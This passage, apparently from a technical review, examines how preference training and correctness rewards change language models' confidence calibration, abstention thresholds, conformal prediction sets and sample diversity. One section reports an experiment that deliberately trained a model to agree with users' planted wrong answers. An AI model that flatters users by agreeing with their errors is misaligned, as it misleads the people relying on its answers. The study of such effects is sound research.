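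The ECE fell because the model became more accurate, even though its confidence also rose. If a model is overconfident at every level of confidence, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy, so adding ECE and accuracy gives the average confidence. By this calculation, Llama3-8B's average confidence rose after PPO in all twelve comparisons, by 0.2 to 2.3 points, but its accuracy usually rose by more. On grade-school mathematics with written reasoning, for example, accuracy rose from 55% to 74% while average confidence rose from about 98.5% to 99.6%. Ratings this uniform are nearly as useless for gating as the flat score in the first section.

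The reward models' preference for high ratings damages verbalized confidence most when the training itself includes ratings. The clearest evidence of this harm comes from the version with added rating requests, where the reward model scored the ratings directly. The AUC dropped to between 0.50 and 0.52 on every test. On the commonsense questions, average confidence rose from about 93% to 99.7%, leaving almost no variation for setting a threshold. A later section covers the ways Leng and colleagues propose to correct the reward.

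### Following a model through its training stages

The copies of a model that open projects publish after each training stage allow a more direct test of which stage changed its confidence. Comparing only finished models can't show this.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* compares three models from one lineage: the base model Mistral-7B, a version after supervised fine-tuning, and a version further trained with DPO. Confidence here is the total probability of all the wordings that share an answer's meaning. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated. This fits the prediction that training with a proper loss preserves calibration and preference training can break it.

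Moon tested the same step in four open projects, using 500 multiple-choice questions with the options in four different orders. Overconfidence here means the average probability of the chosen option minus accuracy. The released models had one more stage after preference training, usually reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers can be checked. The last two columns give the temperature that best corrects each version's probabilities.

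| Project | Overconfidence after supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Released model | Best T after supervised fine-tuning | Best T after preference training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.184 | 0.262 | 0.271 | 2.19 | 3.57 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.103 | 0.238 | 0.271 | 1.49 | 2.66 |
| Tulu 3 8B | 0.189 | 0.252 | 0.274 | 2.13 | 3.12 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 0.160 | 0.254 | 0.230 | 1.95 | 3.14 |

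Preference training raised overconfidence in all four, by an average of 0.093 (95% interval 0.084 to 0.101), while accuracy hardly changed. The best temperature rose by a factor of about 1.5 to 1.8. On a question with two possible answers, sharpening by that factor turns a probability of 0.90 into 0.96 to 0.98.

The damage was almost entirely to calibration, as the sharpening account predicts. Once Moon had fitted a temperature to each version, the ECE before and after preference training differed by at most 0.015. The AUC changed by at most 0.016, falling slightly in three projects and rising slightly in the fourth. A developer who sets a new threshold after preference training would therefore lose little on questions like these, but keeping the old threshold would let through many more wrong answers.

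The four projects aren't independent evidence, because three of them used preference data from the same source. The training stages also differ in both data and method. The models were already overconfident by 0.10 to 0.19 after supervised fine-tuning, so preference training can't be the only cause. A proper loss encourages accurate probabilities only on text like the training examples, and a model's answers to exam questions may be quite different.

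#### Verbalized confidence in the same models

Moon's results for verbalized confidence are different. On 1,000 short factual questions, preference training didn't raise the share of ratings at 90% or higher in any of the four projects. In three of them, the share was already at least 98% and stayed above 96%, so there was little room for an increase. In the fourth, SmolLM3, it fell from 45% to 20%.

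Discrimination improved more often than it declined. For each answer, Moon averaged all the ratings the model might have stated, weighting each by its probability, which gives a finer score than the stated rating alone. After preference training, the AUC of this score rose from 0.57 to 0.76 in OLMo 3, from 0.67 to 0.72 in Tulu 3 and from 0.61 to 0.66 in OLMo 2, and fell from 0.83 to 0.77 in SmolLM3. The AUC of P(True) rose or fell by at most 0.04.

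These results don't contradict Leng and colleagues' finding that reward models are biased toward high confidence ratings. That bias affects a language model only to the extent that its training includes confidence ratings, and these projects' preference data may have contained few of them.

#### Confident errors in Tulu 3

Huang and colleagues used 22,267 factual questions to track Tulu 3 from its base model to its release. They measured confidence in each answer as the average token log-probability, converted back into a probability, and counted the right and wrong answers that scored at least 0.95. The table uses those counts to show how a gate that abstains below that threshold would perform.

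| Stage | Right answers let through (share of all questions) | Wrong answers let through (share of all questions) | Answer rate | Errors among answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6.49% | 0.28% | 7% | 4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 13.25% | 1.16% | 14% | 8% |
| DPO | 21.29% | 2.79% | 24% | 12% |
| Reinforcement learning on correctness | 24.62% | 3.83% | 28% | 13% |

With the threshold fixed at 0.95, the gate would let the model answer four times as many questions by the end of training, and the error rate would more than triple. The answers averaged about three tokens at every stage, so a change in length doesn't explain the increase. Supervised fine-tuning accounts for about a quarter of the added errors, DPO for nearly half and the last stage for the rest.

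Huang and colleagues emphasize the growth in confident errors, but confident correct answers also became much more common. Their counts at a single threshold show that calibration worsened, but not whether the score became worse at separating correct answers from errors. Testing that would require a comparison at matched answer rates.

Their broader comparison covers five pairs of base and finished models, and they report that post-training multiplied confident errors by 10 to 35. These multiples are unreliable because the paper's tables are inconsistent. For Qwen3-8B, confident errors rise from 50 to 1,768 (35 times) in one table but from 92 to 924 (10 times) in two others. Mistral-7B's accuracy falls from 52% to 42% in one table but rises on both sets of questions in another. The base model for Tulu 3 has 63 confident errors in one table, 38 in a second and 23 in a third. However, all the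 tables show an increase in confident errors.

#### The effect of the chat format

Part of the increase comes from the chat template, a fixed layout that marks the user's and the model's turns. Finished models normally receive questions in this template, but Huang and colleagues also tested three of them with the plain prompts they had used for the base models.

| Model | Confident errors, base model | Finished model, plain prompt | Finished model, chat template |
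|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63 | 864 | 1,630 |
| Llama-3-8B | 18 | 108 | 637 |
| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 378 | 924 |

The paper concludes that changes to the model itself explain most of the overconfidence, but removing the template eliminated 49% of the increase in confident errors for Mistral, 66% for Qwen and 85% for Llama. Confident errors still rose at least fourfold without the template, so the training clearly matters, but for Qwen and Llama the template accounts for more of the increase than the training alone.

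*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* cites a finding that could help explain this. Instruction-tuned models are significantly more confident in an answer when the conversation presents it as their own than when the user supplies the same answer. A developer should therefore collect calibration data in the same format that the deployed system uses.

All of this stage-by-stage evidence comes from models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, so the size of the effect in frontier models is uncertain.

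### Rewards for correct answers

A correctness reward can't favor a wrong answer for its style, as a preference reward can, but it can still make a model overconfident. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the model gets the highest expected reward by always giving the answer most likely to be right. Training therefore tends to concentrate probability on that answer, even when it is right only 60% of the time and a calibrated model would give it a probability of 0.6.

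In the projects Moon studied, the stage after preference training had a much smaller effect. Overconfidence rose by a further 0.009 to 0.033 in the three projects that used correctness rewards. Overconfidence fell in SmolLM3's released model, which came from merging models. Huang and colleagues found a larger effect in Tulu 3, where this stage increased confident errors by 37%, from 621 to 852.

*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) compares supervised fine-tuning, the reinforcement learning method GRPO, and DPO by training separate copies of Qwen3-4B-Instruct on identical data. The data covered seven tasks, along with versions in which the model judged its own answers. The supervised copy had an average AUC of 0.879 and an ECE of 0.034. The GRPO copy's AUC was 0.809, and the DPO copy showed a similar pattern. As in Leng and colleagues' experiment, reinforcement learning reduced the gap between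 confidence and accuracy by raising accuracy, without correcting the confidence. The starting model had already been through reinforcement learning, so the supervised result shows that later training can repair some of the damage to a model's confidence. A later section covers such repairs.

#### Before and after reasoning

Correctness rewards can also make confidence worse at one point in an answer and better at another. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) trained three copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same mathematics problems. One learned to imitate correct solutions from a larger model, and another was rewarded for correct final answers. The third used *on-policy distillation*, in which the model writes its own solutions and learns to match the larger model's probability for each token. None received further preference training.

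They measured confidence by how concentrated the model's probabilities were on a few possible next tokens. They took one measurement just before the model began its reasoning and tested whether it predicted which problems the model would solve. They also averaged the measure over each finished solution and used the average to select solutions. The second accuracy column in the table shows the accuracy of answers chosen by a vote among only the most confident 10% of solutions to each problem.

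| Version | AUC before reasoning | Accuracy, all solutions vote | Accuracy, most confident 10% vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.594 | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| Imitation of correct solutions | 0.526 | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| Reward for correct answers | 0.320 | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| On-policy distillation | 0.644 | 58.5% | 53.5% |

After training with correctness rewards, the model's confidence before reasoning was higher on problems it went on to fail. A system that sent the problems with the lowest confidence to a person would therefore have deferred the wrong ones. But the model's confidence in its finished solutions became more useful than in any other version of the model, and selecting solutions by that confidence raised accuracy by 5.4 points.

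The signal with an AUC of 0.320 still carried information, because reversing its ranking would give 0.680, higher than for any of the other versions. A developer who assumed that high confidence meant an easy problem would be misled, but could notice and correct the reversal by checking the signal against labelled problems.

The evidence for a gain from selecting finished solutions is weaker than the average suggests, because most of the gain comes from the 2025 AIME, a competition with only 30 problems. Accuracy rose from 29.3% to 40.7% on the AIME and from 83.2% to 86.7% on MATH500, the largest of the four tests. It didn't change on one test.

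### Training a model to agree with the user

*Sycophancy*, a tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong, is the kind of reward effect that scaling by a single temperature can't undo. Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, deliberately induced sycophancy to try to measure its effect on calibration.

The experiment compared three versions of Qwen3-8B. The first had no further training. The second had supervised fine-tuning on 3,000 trivia questions with correct answers, to control for the effect of additional training. The third had reinforcement learning on prompts with a planted wrong answer. The reward was 1 for agreeing with that answer, -1 for contradicting it and 0.2 for hedging, with up to 0.5 extra for words that expressed certainty. Sahoo tested all three on 1,000 multiple-choice questions in five subjects, using the probability of the chosen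 letter as the confidence score.

| Version | Accuracy | ECE | ECE before correction, 800 questions | ECE after correction, 800 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 55.6% | 0.097 | 0.101 | 0.060 |
| Supervised control | 53.9% | 0.099 | – | 0.037 |
| Trained to agree | 54.9% | 0.103 | 0.107 | 0.042 |

Despite the paper's title, calibration did not collapse. The model trained to agree had an expected calibration error (ECE) 0.006 higher than the untrained model's and about 0.005 higher than the control's. Neither difference was statistically significant (p = 0.38 and p = 0.41).

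The last two columns show whether recalibration can repair the damage. Sahoo used *matrix scaling*, which works like temperature scaling but can also raise or lower the probabilities of particular answer letters, and fitted it on 200 questions. The results give no good evidence of lasting damage. After matrix scaling, the sycophantic model's error was 0.042 and the control's was 0.037. Sahoo concludes from this difference that some damage remains, but the difference is tiny for a test of this size, and the model with no further training had a higher error than either, 0.060.

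These results aren't strong evidence that sycophancy is harmless either. The reward gap between agreeing and contradicting was 2 points and β was 0.1, so at the optimum the odds of agreeing would be about 485 million (exp(20)) times higher than before training. Training stopped after 750 steps, probably far from that point. Sahoo reports that the model corrected the planted error in two of three prompts checked before training, and suggests that its earlier instruction tuning helped it resist. The comparison therefore shows the effect of a short extra round of training on a finished model, not of preference training as a whole.

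The calibration test also left out prompts that contain a user's opinion, where sycophancy should matter most. The planted answers appeared in the training prompts, but the test used ordinary exam questions. In the earlier example with three questions, the reward changed the answer only where there was an answer for it to favor. A better test would include each question twice, once alone and once with a user's wrong suggestion, and compare the model's confidence in the suggested answer. If confidence rose only when the suggestion was present, the problem would not show up in calibration data without user opinions.

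## What happens to sampled answers and prediction sets after preference training?

Prediction sets can still reach their target coverage even if preference training badly distorts a model's probabilities, because the coverage proof holds for any model. A developer who recalibrates after preference training gets the same guarantee as before, but the guarantee doesn't limit the size of the sets. For free text, the guarantee also depends on whether the model still produces the correct answer often enough for a set to include it.

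### Why an old threshold stops working

If the developer keeps a threshold from an earlier version of the model, the calibration scores come from one model and the new question's score comes from another. The new score is no longer equally likely to take any rank among the calibration scores, so the proof of coverage no longer applies.

The melting-point question shows how this can affect a gate. The model gave tungsten 0.62 and rhenium 0.33, so at a τ of 0.25 the set contained both and the singleton gate made the model abstain. If preference training sharpens the probabilities by a factor of 1.8, about the largest change in temperature that Moon measured, tungsten rises to 0.75 and rhenium falls to 0.24. At the same τ, the set then contains only tungsten, so the gate lets the model answer even though the training added no information about metals.

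Recalibration takes little work for multiple-choice questions, because the developer can run the new model on the old calibration questions and reuse their known answers. For free text, a person or program also has to mark the new model's answers. In both cases, the developer can reuse the old questions only if the new model didn't train on them. Otherwise the model will do better on them than on new questions, and the old and new questions will no longer be exchangeable.

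In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) measured how far coverage can fall without retraining, when only the temperature and the quantization (the number of bits that store each model weight) change. They ran eight models with up to 7 billion parameters at 4 bits and a temperature of 0.5, using the fixed rule with a 90% target. The table compares thresholds from these same settings with thresholds from 11 others, averaged over the models.

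| Test | Coverage, same settings | Coverage, average of other settings | Coverage, worst other setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 90.2% | 63.9% | 50.8% |
| Commonsense questions | 91.2% | 82.7% | 78.9% |
| Topic classification | 90.1% | 86.3% | 82.7% |

Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 doubles the sharpness, a slightly larger increase than preference training caused in Moon's projects. Some of the other settings used temperatures of 1.5 or 2, which is an even bigger change. The results therefore probably overstate the loss from keeping the same threshold after preference training, but they show that sharpening alone can cause a large loss.

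A mismatch can also raise coverage. On topic classification, average coverage over the other settings ranged from 79.5% to 94.6% for individual models. Accuracy may explain part of this. Sharpening tends to push the correct answers to similar questions below the old threshold if that threshold came from a question the model got wrong, and further above it if the model is so accurate that the threshold came from a question it got right.

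Doula and Mühlhäuser also tried calibrating each setting separately and then using the lowest of the resulting inclusion thresholds. This restored the target coverage in nearly every case but made the sets larger. It protects a developer who switches between the calibrated settings, but not one who installs a new model.

### Why the sets change size

Two invented models with the same accuracy can need very different sets. Suppose both answer ten-option questions and both get 90 of 99 calibration questions right. They give these probabilities:

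| Model and result | Chosen answer | Correct answer | Each other option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious, right | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.02 |
| Cautious, wrong | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.025 |
| Confident, right | 0.982 | 0.982 | 0.002 |
| Confident, wrong | 0.991 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

With α = 0.05, the position is ⌈100 × 0.95⌉ = 95, so τ is the fifth-lowest probability that the model gave to a correct answer. The nine lowest of these probabilities come from questions the model got wrong, so τ is 0.2 for the cautious model and 0.001 for the confident one.

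The cautious model's sets contain one answer when it is right and two when it is wrong, for an average of 1.1. The confident model's sets always contain all ten options, because even its least likely options have a probability of at least 0.001. A singleton gate would let the cautious model answer 91% of questions and the confident model none. Five errors among 99 questions are enough to lower τ to 0.001 if the model gives the correct answer only that probability in each. If the confident model had made only four such errors, and had given the correct answer 0.2 in its other five errors, its τ would also be 0.2.

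A looser target produces the opposite problem. With α = 0.1, τ is the tenth-lowest probability, which comes from a question the model got right, so it is 0.82 for the cautious model and 0.982 for the confident one. Both models now get singletons whenever they are right, and both have 91% coverage. When the cautious model is wrong, its set is empty, so the gate blocks every error, but the confident model's errors produce sets containing only the wrong answer, and the gate lets all of them through.

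Sharper probabilities can also shrink sets. Suppose the confident model gives each wrong option a probability of only 0.0001 on two thirds of the questions it gets right. At the 95% target, the sets for those questions then contain a single option, and the average set falls from 10 options to 4.5. So sets grow only if training lowers the correct answer's probability, on questions the model gets wrong, by more than it lowers the wrong options' probabilities on other questions.

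#### The effect of temperature

Changing the temperature changes the model's probabilities, and recalibrating moves the cutoff with them. With two options per question, the fixed rule then gives exactly the same sets as before, because the order of the probabilities across questions stays the same. With more options the order can change, but often not by much. *Aerial Image Classification in Scarce and Unconstrained Environments via Conformal Prediction* (2025) ran one test with more than two options and found a negligible effect on the fixed rule's sets.

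Adaptive sets are more sensitive because the adaptive rule adds up the small probabilities of many unlikely answers. *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers* (Dabah and Tirer, 2024) found that temperature scaling made coverage more even across classes but enlarged the adaptive sets. *Conformal Prediction for Deep Classifier via Label Ranking* (Huang, Xi and colleagues, 2024) replaced the probabilities with ranks, which cut the average adaptive set for one image classifier from 88 labels to 6. Image classifiers often choose among 1,000 labels, so the effect is probably smaller on multiple-choice questions.

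#### Set sizes in tuned language models

Ye and colleagues compared the base versions of Llama-2 with the chat versions, which were trained with both supervised fine-tuning and RLHF. With the same plain prompt, the chat models with 7 and 13 billion parameters were more accurate than their base models but had larger prediction sets. The 70-billion chat model was less accurate than its base model and also had larger sets. Switching the chat models from the plain prompt to the chat format lowered their accuracy and made their sets larger still at all three sizes. These comparisons can't separate the effect of preference training from that of supervised fine-tuning, and the models date from 2023.

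*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found a similar pattern in newer models. It tested six pairs of original and instruction-tuned models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with up to 70 billion parameters, and the tuned versions were more accurate but less well calibrated. Instruction tuning doesn't always make prediction sets larger, though. In the KnowNo tests, the instruction-tuned model had smaller sets than the original.

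The choice of preference-training method may matter too. *LatentCP-DPO* (2026) trained copies of Qwen3-8B with several methods and built sets from six ready-made responses to each prompt. The paper's own method gave the smallest sets at 49 of 50 coverage levels between 75% and 95%. A developer can also leave the model unchanged and learn a better score for building the sets. *Prune 'n Predict* did this for 27 combinations of model and test. Sets shrank at similar coverage in 17 of them, while in six others both set size and coverage fell.

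Confident errors lower τ in practice. In *PromptShift-CRC*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) ran Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 2,565 MMLU questions, and it answered 60.5% correctly. For 90% coverage, τ would have to be between 0.02 and 0.045, depending on the subject area, so an option with a probability of 5% would always enter the set. The median probability of the correct answer ranged from 0.45 in the hardest area to 0.90 in the easiest, but this made little difference to τ, which depends on the worst errors. They didn't test the base model, so the result doesn't show how much of the low τ comes from post-training.

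### Do sampled answers become too similar?

Sample agreement is a useful score only if the model gives different answers when it is likely to be wrong. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* drew 50 samples per question in more than 650 experiments. When base models answered directly, the share of samples that gave the most common answer was nearly always a well-calibrated confidence score, even in models with under 1 billion parameters. Instruction-tuned models were often overconfident. Base models that wrote out their reasoning were underconfident on mathematics. On grade-school problems, their most common answer was almost always right, though many samples disagreed with it.

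Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, sampled ten answers from Qwen3-14B to each of 790 TruthfulQA questions and used a program to group similar answers. On 40% of the questions, all ten answers fell into one group. Semantic entropy is zero on these questions whether the answer is right or wrong, so its AUC for telling them apart is 0.500 by definition.

*Token entropy* still had an AUC of 0.603 on the same questions. It measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, averaged over a single answer, so it doesn't depend on differences between samples. Over all 790 questions, its AUC was 0.599, compared with 0.548 for semantic entropy. Both are weak signals for deciding whether to answer, and the labels came from a small model that often disagreed with the reference answers. On grade-school mathematics, token entropy had an AUC of 0.724, compared with 0.849 for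 response length.

#### Which stage of training is responsible?

Liu repeated the sampling with other models on the first 200 questions. Zephyr is a version of Mistral-7B trained with DPO.

| Model | Questions with one group | Average groups in ten answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, base | 1.0% | 9.26 |
| Qwen3-14B, instruction-tuned | 28.5% | 3.58 |
| Mistral-7B, base | 0.0% | 9.28 |
| Mistral-7B after supervised fine-tuning | 1.5% | 8.63 |
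| Zephyr, after DPO | 4.0% | 8.01 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 0.0% | 9.46 |
| Tulu 3 after supervised fine-tuning | 0.0% | 9.02 |
| Tulu 3, released | 0.5% | 9.31 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, instruction-tuned | 5.5% | 7.27 |
| Mistral-7B, instruction-tuned | 1.0% | 7.87 |

The difference between the two versions of Qwen3-14B is large, but it reflects all of post-training, so it doesn't show which stage caused it. Liu concludes from the Zephyr and Tulu 3 results that DPO is the main cause, but the evidence is weak. Zephyr's 4.0% is only eight questions, and supervised fine-tuning reduced the average number of groups by about as much as DPO did. In Tulu 3, fine-tuning reduced the number of groups, and the later stages reversed most of that reduction.

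*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) also suggests that preference training isn't the only cause. It measured how far models' samples were from a target distribution, on a scale from 0 to 1. Instruction tuning raised this error by 0.15 in Llama-3.1-8B, whose training included RLHF, and by 0.26 in Mistral-7B-v0.3, whose public description mentions only supervised fine-tuning. Extra pretraining on ordinary text and code did not raise the error.

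#### Same wording or same meaning?

The 40% figure depends heavily on how answers are grouped. Liu's main method groups two answers together if they share enough pairs of adjacent letters, which measures wording more than meaning. Grouping by *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, raised the figure to 79%. On a set of 200 questions, grouping by whether each answer logically implies the other gave 6% to 9%, compared with 28.5% for letter pairs.

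The gap is even wider for the instruction-tuned Mistral-7B. When its answers were grouped by letter pairs, 1% of questions had only one group. When two embedding models grouped the answers on a set of 50 questions, the shares were 78% and 92%. The two embedding models' group counts per question were almost uncorrelated (0.03). Liu counts this as independent confirmation, but it could also mean that at least one of the embedding models groups answers poorly.

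Answer length also affects how often all the sampled answers to a question fall into one group. Liu's main test cut answers off at 40 tokens. In a smaller test with Qwen3-14B, raising the limit to 200 tokens reduced the share of questions with only one group from 32% to 8%, because longer answers can differ more in wording. Raising the sampling temperature helped less, and the share was still 38% at a temperature of 1.5.

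Sampling can still work well after instruction tuning. *Kernel Language Entropy* (2024) measures how similar sampled answers are in meaning instead of sorting them into groups. It clearly beat earlier methods on instruction-tuned models but only slightly on the others. Liu suggests distrusting sampling when all the answers fall into a single group for more than 5% of questions. But unanimous answers do no harm if they are right, so a developer should also check how often they are wrong.

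#### The consequence for free-text sets

Free-text sets contain only sampled answers, so they can miss the correct answer more often when the samples vary less. Suppose a base model gives a wrong answer 80% of the time and the correct one 20% of the time. Ten independent samples then all miss the correct answer 0.8¹⁰, or 11%, of the time. If training sharpens these probabilities by the same factor of 1.8, the correct answer's share falls to 7.6%, and ten samples miss it 45% of the time. Keeping the miss rate at or below 10% would then take 30 samples instead of 11.

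Sharpening also helps when the correct answer is already the most common, but ten samples would rarely miss it in that case. A model's single answers can therefore become more accurate while its samples include the correct answer for fewer questions. Liu counted groups, not correct answers, so the study doesn't show how large this loss is. A developer has to remeasure the lowest achievable miss rate after each update, using the methods described earlier.

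Rescoring the samples can't recover a correct answer that none of them contains. Karimi, Meyappan and Samavi (2026), in *LLMs Uncertainty Quantification via Adaptive Conformal Semantic Entropy*, give an example in which nine of ten samples name Sydney as the capital of Australia and one names Canberra. The normalized entropy is 0.55, below the abstention threshold of 0.58, so the system would answer "Sydney". Their method raises the score when the groups of equivalent answers look unreliable, here to 0.62, and the system abstains. But the method works by multiplying the odds u / (1 − u), where u is the normalized entropy. If all ten samples say Sydney, u is zero, multiplying the odds leaves it at zero, and the system answers "Sydney".

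### When the questions change after calibration

A threshold can also fail when users start asking different questions. In the earlier example with 80 easy and 20 hard questions, the sets covered all the easy ones and half the hard ones, for 90% coverage overall. If hard questions rise to half the total, coverage drops to 75%.

Confidence thresholds have the same weakness. Suppose a threshold lets a model answer every easy question, with 3% errors, and half of the hard ones, with 40% errors. If 20 of every 100 questions are hard, 7% of the answers it gives are wrong. If 50 are hard, 15% are wrong, even though the model and the threshold haven't changed. Changes in the retrieved documents can have a similar effect. *URAG* (Nguyen, Dang and colleagues, 2026) found that higher accuracy usually came with smaller prediction sets, but that this relationship didn't hold when the retrieved documents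 were irrelevant.

#### Weighting the calibration questions

If a developer has new questions but not their answers, one remedy is to give more weight to the calibration questions that resemble them. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, do this in three steps:

1. Convert the old and new questions into embeddings and train a classifier to tell them apart.
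2. Weight each calibration question by the odds that the classifier gives to its being new, adjusted for the number of questions of each kind.
3. Choose the threshold as before, but add up weights instead of counting questions. The unknown new question gets the largest weight of any calibration question.

In the earlier example with 19 calibration questions, suppose the five with the lowest probabilities are of a kind that has become common, so each has a weight of 3 and the other 14 have a weight of 1. The new question also has a weight of 3, which brings the total to 32. The calibration questions with probabilities at or above τ must make up at least 90% of that total, or 28.8. Without the question at 0.08, their weight would be only 26, so τ falls from 0.25 to 0.08. The prediction set for the treaty question then grows from one option to all four.

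Lin and colleagues tested 16 open models on all 272 ordered pairs of 17 MMLU subjects, calibrating on one subject and testing on the other. With ordinary calibration and a 90% coverage target, every model fell well short on some pairs, and several fell short on more than half. Weighting raised every model's median coverage, helped most where the shortfall was worst, and enlarged the prediction sets only modestly.

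The weighted guarantee is weaker than the original one because coverage can fall below the target. The shortfall depends on how much the scores differ between the weighted calibration questions and the new ones, and nobody can calculate it without the new answers. Weighting also can't replace recalibration after a model update, because the old scores still come from the old model. *Conformal Calibration Transfer* (2026) addresses a related problem, in which the form of the input changes, by using unlabelled examples in both forms.

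Another option is to reject unfamiliar inputs before the model answers. *SCP-NL2TL* (2026) tests such a filter together with a confidence threshold, in a system that translates instructions into formal logic. In four of six tests with shifted inputs, the filter rejected 5% to 16% of the inputs that the threshold would have accepted. Of these rejected inputs, 39% to 72% had plausible but wrong translations, and the rest had correct ones. In the other two tests, the filter added almost nothing.

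#### Updating the threshold as answers arrive

If the correct answer becomes known after each question, the system can adjust its threshold continuously. *Adaptive conformal inference*, which *Practical Advantages of Online Conformal Prediction for Data Streams* (2026) traces to work by Gibbs and Candès from 2021, changes the working miss rate after each question:

new αₜ = old αₜ + γ(α − miss),

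where a miss counts as 1 and a success as 0. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.02, a miss lowers αₜ by 0.018, which makes the next set larger, and a success raises it by 0.002. One miss therefore balances nine successes, and the long-run miss rate settles at 10%. The same rule can control a confidence threshold if a "miss" means that the model answered and was wrong.

This works for any sequence of questions, even if the model changes partway through. After T questions, the average miss rate differs from α by at most (max(α, 1 − α) + γ) / (Tγ). For the values above, that is 4.6 percentage points after 1,000 questions. But the average can hide long runs of misses, and the system needs to be given the correct answer after every question. If people check only the questions the model defers, they won't find the errors in the answers the gate let through.

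Opoku and Banahene tested whether weighting adds anything to this update. On simulated streams with a 90% target, a fixed threshold covered 33% of cases, while every method with the update came within 2 points of the target. Removing the update from their combined method raised the miss rate from 9% to 21% just after a shift. At similar thresholds, adding weighting to the update changed that rate by about half a point at most.

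Tests on real outputs showed smaller differences. On MMLU, a fixed threshold did as well as the others because the worst errors were similar in every subject area. The second test limited the toxicity of text from GPT-2, a small model from 2019, as the prompts changed. Just after a shift, the fixed threshold missed 14% of cases and the updated ones missed about 10%. These results favor the online update when correct answers arrive quickly, but weighting is more useful when a developer has only the new questions.

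## Can reliable abstention be restored after preference training?

If preference training has made a model overconfident, a developer can recalibrate its confidence scores without changing the model, retrain it with a reward for accurate confidence, or state a confidence threshold for answering in the prompt. Recalibration works well with enough labelled questions of the right kind, but it can't improve how the scores rank answers, which retraining sometimes can. Stating a threshold takes almost no effort, but models follow stated thresholds poorly.

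### Recalibrating outside the model

Preference training mainly sharpens token probabilities, so fitting a single temperature, sometimes a large one, restores much of the lost calibration. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) fitted a temperature for GPT-4o on 1,000 SimpleQA questions converted to four-option multiple choice. The best value was 4.1, which turns a probability of 0.98 on a two-answer question into 0.72. The expected calibration error (ECE) after scaling was 0.046.

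Temperature scaling fits only one number, but more flexible methods need more labelled answers from the current model. The matrix scaling that Sahoo used fits 20 numbers for four options. The table gives the ECE after scaling with different numbers of labelled questions, out of 1,000 in total.

| Labelled questions | 50 | 100 | 150 | 200 | 300 | 400 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised control | 0.108 | 0.046 | 0.043 | 0.037 | 0.051 | 0.046 | 0.040 |
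| Trained to agree | 0.077 | 0.052 | 0.050 | 0.042 | 0.065 | 0.064 | 0.066 |

With 50 labels, scaling did not improve the control's initial ECE of 0.099. The increase in error beyond 200 labels is probably noise, because using more questions for calibration leaves fewer for testing. Sahoo's main results use 200 labels, which happens to give the lowest error for both models, so those results look slightly better than a developer should expect.

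Moon measured how much labelled answers improve a gate that decides whether a model answers or abstains. The gate used P(True) scores from OLMo 3 7B and a threshold of 0.75, with 3 points deducted for each wrong answer. Without recalibration, the average score was −0.89 points per question. Recalibrating with 100 labelled answers raised the average to −0.04, compared with 0.02 for 200 labelled answers and 0.04 for 2,540.

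The labelled questions also have to resemble the ones the model will be asked. Suppose a high score is four times as common among right answers as among wrong ones. If the model gets 60% of questions right, the odds that a high-scoring answer is right are 1.5 × 4 = 6, which is a probability of 86%. If it gets only 20% right, the odds are 0.25 × 4 = 1, a probability of 50%. The same score should therefore pass a 75% threshold on the easier questions and fail it on the harder ones.

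Moon found this problem when moving between TriviaQA and PopQA, two sets of short factual questions. PopQA's subjects range from famous to obscure. With labels from TriviaQA and a threshold of 0.75, the gate let the model answer 29% of the PopQA questions, and the result scored worse than abstaining on all of them. With labels from PopQA, the gate was too cautious on TriviaQA.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

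#### Correcting the reward model's bias

Leng and colleagues propose two ways to stop reward models from favoring high confidence ratings. *PPO-M* changes the reward model before reinforcement learning begins. It takes pairs of preferred and rejected responses and makes two copies of each response, one with a high rating and one with a low rating. It then fine-tunes the reward model R to reduce

loss = −log σ(R(preferred, high) − R(preferred, low)) − log σ(R(rejected, low) − R(rejected, high)).

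The loss falls when the reward model scores the high rating above the low one on a preferred response and below it on a rejected response.

*PPO-C* leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its scores during training. It removes the confidence rating from a response, gets the reward model's score r for the rest, and compares r with a running average r̄ of earlier scores. If s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, the language model then earns

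reward = r + 2(r − r̄)(s − 0.5).

Suppose the average is 1. A response that scores 1.5 earns 1.9 if the model states a confidence of 0.9 and 1.1 if it states 0.1. A response that scores 0.5 earns 0.1 if the model states 0.9 and 0.9 if it states 0.1.

Both methods work with ordinary preference data and don't need correct answers, but they don't reward accurate probabilities. The PPO-C reward is linear in the confidence rating s, so the best rating is 1 for any response the model expects to beat the average and 0 for any other. PPO-M trains the reward model on whether a rating should be high or low, but not on how high. A response can also win a comparison for its style and still be wrong.

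Leng and colleagues report lower expected calibration error (ECE) than ordinary PPO gives, with similar or better accuracy. On grade-school mathematics, PPO-M lowered Llama3-8B's ECE by 6.4 percentage points and raised its accuracy by 2.7 points. If the model was still overconfident at every confidence level, the accuracy gain accounts for 2.7 points of the ECE reduction, and average confidence fell by only about 3.7 points.

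#### Scoring the confidence alone

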